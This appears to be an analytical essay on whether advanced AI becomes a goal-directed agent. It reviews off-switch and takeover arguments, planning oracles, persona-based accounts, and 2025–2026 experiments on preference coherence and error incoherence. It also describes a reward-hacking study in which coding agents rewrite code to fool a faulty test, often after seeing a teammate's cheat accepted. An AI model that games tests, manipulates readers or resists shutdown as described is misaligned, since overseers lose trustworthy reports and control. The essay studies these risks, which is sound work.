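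Shah largely accepted this for an agent that already cares about something, and agreed that it could take a system from weak goals to strong ones. The earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all, remained in doubt. Shah thought it questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything. By the end of the exchange the disagreement was fairly small, and Shah had proposed replacing the question of goal-directedness with the more concrete question of whether the system considers many plans, predicts their consequences, scores them by some simple measure and carries out the one with the best score. This procedure is very close to the last three steps of Yudkowsky's loop.

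### Can an AI leave out part of the loop?

If the danger comes from forecasting, choosing and acting, developers could try to build a powerful AI that omits at least one of the three. Yudkowsky considers two such designs.

A planning oracle writes plans for people to carry out. A standard agent would output the plan π with the highest E[U | do(π)], the expected utility of outputting π, including its effect on readers. The oracle instead maximises E[U | do(π), people follow π], the expected utility if people follow the plan. Suppose a thorough flood plan would save 1,000 lives but has a 20% chance of being adopted, while a weaker plan with a stirring introduction would save 400 and has a 90% chance. The standard agent writes the weaker plan, because it expects that plan to save 360 lives (90% of 400) and the thorough one to save 200 (20% of 1,000). The oracle writes the thorough plan, which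 would save more lives if followed. It has no reason to manipulate anybody, because it evaluates every plan as if people will follow it.

This change to the fourth step of the loop is essential. Restricting an ordinary agent to a text channel only interrupts the fifth step, and the agent will then choose its words for their effect on its readers. Even a true oracle could produce a harmful plan if its utility function is wrong, and people who followed the plan without understanding it would be carrying out the fifth step for it.

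An imitator outputs what a particular human would do, which changes the third and fourth steps. It forecasts consequences only where this helps it guess the human's next action. But people plan, so a good imitator has to represent planning internally. Yudkowsky worries that this might also bring the dangers of planning. His concern seems less clear here than in his objection to the text-only agent, because an accurate copy of a decent person's planning would include their reluctance to hurt anyone.

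Other designs could be safe but useless. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that only estimates probabilities and never searches for a good action. It might be unable to manage its own thinking, since it couldn't choose its next thought based on where that thought would lead. Another AI might start out only repeating rewarded behaviour, then learn to plan internally because planning earned the most reward. Natural selection did something similar when it produced humans. The developers could easily miss this planning, since it would happen outside the part of the program they designed to make decisions.

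All these failures are hypothetical, and Yudkowsky presents them that way. He thinks a good proposal would have to identify which properties cause which dangers, and which properties some important task needs. It also has to deal with competitors, because an AI that only answers questions does nothing to stop someone else from building one that acts.

Eric Drexler's 2019 model, Comprehensive AI Services, is more optimistic. He expects very advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One might design a chip, another test the design, and a third improve the software the other two use. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including AI research, without any single system having long-term goals. For example, running for another year wouldn't help a translation service do its job once it has finished its page. Ngo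 pointed out that a utility function over final states can't express limits of this kind, because they concern how a job gets done.

Route planners already work like this. Critics answer that a route planner uses a map that people gave it, while a general AI has to build its own model of the world, and that model may include its own off-switch. The bigger difficulty for Drexler is probably commercial, because people want to hand over a whole project and come back when it's done. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly by its ability to complete tasks autonomously over hours, days or weeks. Such a system goes through the whole loop, even if it calls on many specialised services.

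### The dispute in 2026

Amodei takes the risk of AI takeover seriously but rejects the claim that first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable. He criticises the argument that an AI trained on a huge variety of tasks will learn to seek power everywhere because gaining power helps with most of them. He thinks this reasoning about incentives is too vague to be a proof. In particular, it assumes that an AI has a "single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursues it in a clean, consequentialist way.

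Anthropic's research suggests to him that real models are much messier. They first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a range of humanlike characters, or "personas". Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than installing a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a job, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods purely from the intended result. A coding model might infer that seizing a data centre would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still just write the program.

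His own version of the risk is broader. AI models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might read too many stories about AI rebellions and act one out, or decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might even seek power because its persona is power-hungry, without calculating that power would be useful. If he is right, a system could be dangerous even if it fits the standard-agent description poorly.

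Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, calls Amodei's account of the pessimists a straw man. He argues that power helps with any goal it doesn't directly contradict, whether the AI has one simple goal or a complicated set of them. A commenter there quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wants paperclips and staples is no safer than one that wants only paperclips. The commenter adds that having many goals may not produce a varied world. If the AI loses interest in paperclips after the first million but always wants more staples, it eventually uses nearly everything to make staples.

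Mowshowitz is right on this point, and the off-switch argument doesn't depend on an AI having a single goal or a narrow one. But Amodei also doubts that AI systems choose their methods purely by results, and this doubt matters much more. Mowshowitz answers that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that it should become more powerful, and that AI will lose its psychological complexity as it gets more capable. The first claim seems too strong, since plenty of capable people see that power would be useful and don't pursue it. The second is a prediction about how far optimisation will go, and Mowshowitz supports it mainly by comparing AI with humans who become very good at something.

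Steven Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) gives a more detailed reason to expect the change ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). He argues that the only two practical ways for an AI to do impressive things are to imitate people who do them and to search for actions that achieve some objective. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and planning algorithms both search for such actions, and he expects them to produce ruthless behaviour unless someone finds a way to prevent it. For example, the aim "it's good if the human is happy" becomes maximising the probability that the human is happy, perhaps by drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

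Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, so he more or less agrees with Amodei about why they aren't ruthless. But he doesn't think imitation can lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To develop new sciences without an outside teacher, as humans did, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep. Unless that choice depended on how well the ideas worked, errors would accumulate. Over time, what the models had learned from humans would matter less and less. He concludes that either a different kind of AI will overtake language models, or developers will make language models much more consequentialist.

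Commenters replied that rewards already play a growing part in training language models, and that a system which begins by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as it learns to plan. Humans are a partial counterexample to Byrnes, since they plan towards outcomes and mostly aren't ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave them, and says nobody knows how to build an equivalent. Language models have also gone further beyond human knowledge than one might expect from his argument. Amodei described them as beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and AI has since solved some famous ones. By Byrnes's own reasoning, this suggests that they now rely less on imitation than he thought.

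MIRI's current case also depends more on training than on coherence theorems. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks will tend to make it act as if it wants things, and that developers cannot reliably choose which things. This supports the first step of the off-switch argument with a claim about how people build AI, which is the kind of support Shah asked for. Evidence from real systems could weaken that claim.

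The book's argument also doesn't depend on an AI that rapidly makes itself smarter, an idea that MIRI has discussed since its early days. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, notes that the book's main scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much until late in the story. The AI still has to be capable enough to defeat human attempts to stop it.

Joe Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. His own approach to safety is to control both what AI systems want and what they can do, well enough for people to use the systems' work. Limiting what an AI can do might prevent a disaster even if its goals have gone wrong, but this becomes harder as the AI gets better at finding options its developers overlooked.

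## How to check a current AI system against the list

Most AI systems that people now call agents are language models running inside a larger program. On its own, a model takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing once the conversation ends. The surrounding program lets it run code or search the web, feeds the results back to it and may save notes for later. Tools let the model act, observe the result and try again, which completes Yudkowsky's loop, and memory lets it carry an aim from one session to the next. The same model can therefore score differently on the list with and without tools and memory, so a test result applies only to the set-up that the researchers used.

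### Coherent preferences

The usual test is to have a model choose between two outcomes at a time and check for circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs and 120 triples. The three choices within a triple can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a model that chose at random would make about 30 triples circular, and rarely fewer than 20. A count of five would show that the choices follow some order, but not that the model cares about that order, since a program that always picks whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet would produce no circular triples.

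In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues ran this kind of test on 23 language models without tools. They used 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and presented each pair in both orders. In the largest models, preferences were circular in under 1% of the sampled triples. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

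This is strong evidence of ordered preferences but weaker evidence of completeness, because the test forces a choice. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option had that label. It chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as indifference and score it as a 50–50 choice. But an extra dollar should break exact indifference. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, that would look more like a preferential gap. Averaging over the two orders hides the difference between indifference and a gap.

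Translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos or changing the option labels barely affected how the two tested models ranked outcomes. Changing what the question implied had a much larger effect. The paper reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A commenter reran the experiment with the released code and got a ratio of about six to one. When the commenter reworded the options to make clear that saving one group meant letting the other die, the ratio fell to 1.7 to one. The paper's lead author replied that the new wording describes a different situation, but agreed that the models have no single utility function. The countries stayed in the same order after the rewording, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them changed, and expected utility depends on those sizes.

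In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) directly test whether the gaps in value between options are consistent. If a model estimates that someone would pay $10 for a mug and $25 for a lamp, it should also estimate that they would pay $15 to swap the mug for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. The answers were estimates of a person's preferences, so the result doesn't settle whether a model has coherent preferences of its own.

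Circular preferences also appear in newer models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven openly available models to choose between every pair of 50 items on each of four topics. When the topic was whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Their statistical test is stricter than counting circles. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

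Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent orderings and draws on one or another each time it answers, like the company board whose members' votes form a cycle. A mixture of orderings often predicted the choices better than a single one. But a small model, OLMo 3 7B, appeared to have nearly five orderings even when asked which of two cities has more people. That can't be a conflict of values, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from not knowing the facts well.

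*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the most troublesome result for the standard-agent picture. The study first replicated an earlier result by fitting utilities to the choices of seven recent models and correctly predicting 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a mock competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the prize. Entries for an outcome the writer had ranked highly beat entries for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because entries written under an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

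A standard agent's preferences have to steer what it does, so finding that a model writes equally well whatever the stakes matters more than finding a few circular preferences. But developers may have trained these models to write that way, and their preferences might still show in a task where they choose what to do instead of how well to do it.

### Consistent pursuit of an aim

An agent with a stable aim should end up in much the same place each time it attempts a task, even when that is the wrong place. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to divide a model's errors into a systematic part and a random part. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. The total error is bias² + variance. Here are two imaginary heating controllers that should each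 bring a room to 20°C, with four attempts apiece:

| | Temperatures reached | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller X | 23, 23, 25, 25 | 24 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| Controller Y | 15, 17, 23, 25 | 20 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 100% |

X and Y are equally bad at the job, but X behaves as if its goal were a warmer room, while Y is erratic. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence".

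"The Hot Mess of AI" measured what share of a model's errors is random, generally using at least 30 samples per question. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and now well behind the best models. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions answered without tools, and others required the model to use tools to repair real software. On both kinds, the random share of errors grew as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The paper predicts that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

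Critics on LessWrong disputed how much this shows. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results of the main experiment, which sorts questions by how long the models reasoned about them, have other possible explanations. For instance, harder questions could cause both long reasoning and scattered answers. The hot mess paper partly addresses this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question, and the long ones were still more random at similar accuracy. Even so, a model may reason for longer because its attempt has already gone wrong.

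*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical measure isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. For example, if controller X improved until it reached 20, 20, 22 and 22, its total error would fall from 17 to 2 and it would be more dependable by any ordinary standard, yet the random share of its error would rise from 6% to 50%. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, answered a related objection by pointing out that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but put no real pressure on how it divides into random and systematic error. That is a fair reason to study the division, but the measure still can't show whether a system has become better or worse at pursuing an aim.

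This test can also miss a goal or suggest one where there is none. An agent that tried a different way of escaping on each attempt would look random if the test scored its individual actions. A model that makes the same arithmetic mistake every time has no random error, but it has no goal either. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with a clear right answer, where they believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, the systematic error this causes could come to dominate as models improve. People who worry about misaligned goals have this case in mind.

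Tools can also change the score. In one experiment, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't average its actions in the world, because it can't take them back. But a program that makes a model check its work before acting might make the whole system much more consistent than the model alone.

### World models

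Asking a system what would happen if it took a given action is not a conclusive test for a world model, because a good answer might come from memory and play no part in its decisions. Another approach is to look at what the system can do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its surroundings, however its developers built it.

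The proof shows how to recover the agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some fixed probability P. An experimenter tells the agent to press it ten times and lets it commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent commits to the more likely goal. The experimenter repeats the offer with different values of k. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about seven, the experimenter can infer from its choices that P is about 0.7.

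If the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, on goals with up to n steps, the estimate of P is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.23 for ten-step goals and 0.03 for 500-step goals. Agents that handle longer tasks must therefore have more accurate models. An agent that cares only about the next outcome is an exception. Richens and colleagues show that even perfect behaviour by such an agent gives no information about the probabilities.

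They also trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the world's rules with low average error. A machine that acts at random, like Shah's twitching robot, would fail the competence requirement.

The theorem assumes that the world is finite, has fixed rules, and is fully visible to the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The original theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Permanent shutdown breaks this assumption because the agent can't switch itself back on, so the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent understands its own off-switch. It also doesn't show that an agent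 uses its world model to plan. The competence requirement is hard to check for a language model with tools, because success on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee success on the many others that the theorem requires.

### Response to incentives

An agent that plans around rewards should act differently when the rewards change, even if it has no example to follow. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes close to testing this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent could read and write files, run tests and submit code, and received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

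When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect was smaller but still large in some other OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

This could be planning for reward, where the agent learns that cheating gets work accepted and cheats because it wants its work accepted. It could also be imitation, because the agent's honest attempts keep failing and the record contains a method that works. But one result is hard to explain as imitation. Vaid showed some lone agents no cheats but told them that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted, and 30 out of 68 cheated. Among agents who had an empty record and weren't told this,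 4 out of 68 cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a cheat carried a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the cheater.

But 68% of the agents still imitated behavior that had earned a penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. An agent that planned only for acceptance would have little reason to do this. Imitation explains it better, though the agents weren't simply copying code, since every cheating agent wrote its own in the experiment that checked.

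Vaid favours a third explanation, that agents treat acceptance as permission because it shows what the group tolerates. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and a note admitting that the test was faulty cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%. All three explanations probably play a part. To separate them, researchers would have to vary how much the agent gains from acceptance, for example by rewarding honest reports of a faulty test more than passing it. An agent that plans for reward should then switch to reporting, even with a record full of accepted cheats.

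The same experiments show how much the set-up matters. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The model was the same throughout, so most of the habit must have been in the conversation. A developer who tested the model alone would have found a cheating rate of 7%.

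### The four tests side by side

| Property | Test | Finding | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent preferences | Choices between pairs of outcomes, mostly by bare models | Under 1% circular triples in the largest models of Mazeika and colleagues; more inconsistency in Chawla and colleagues | Preferred outcomes did not improve the models' work in Zhou and Ackerman |
| Consistent pursuit of an aim | Random share of errors over repeated attempts, with and without tools | The share rises with longer reasoning and more actions; size has mixed effects | Consistent errors need not come from a goal |
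| World models | Recovering the world's rules from an agent's choices | Proved for agents competent at many multi-step goals | The agent may not use the model to plan, and the model may leave out the agent itself |
| Response to incentives | Changing what agents see about accepted cheats, with tools and shared records | Cheating rose from 7% alone to 94% after an accepted cheat | Imitation and apparent permission explain part of it |
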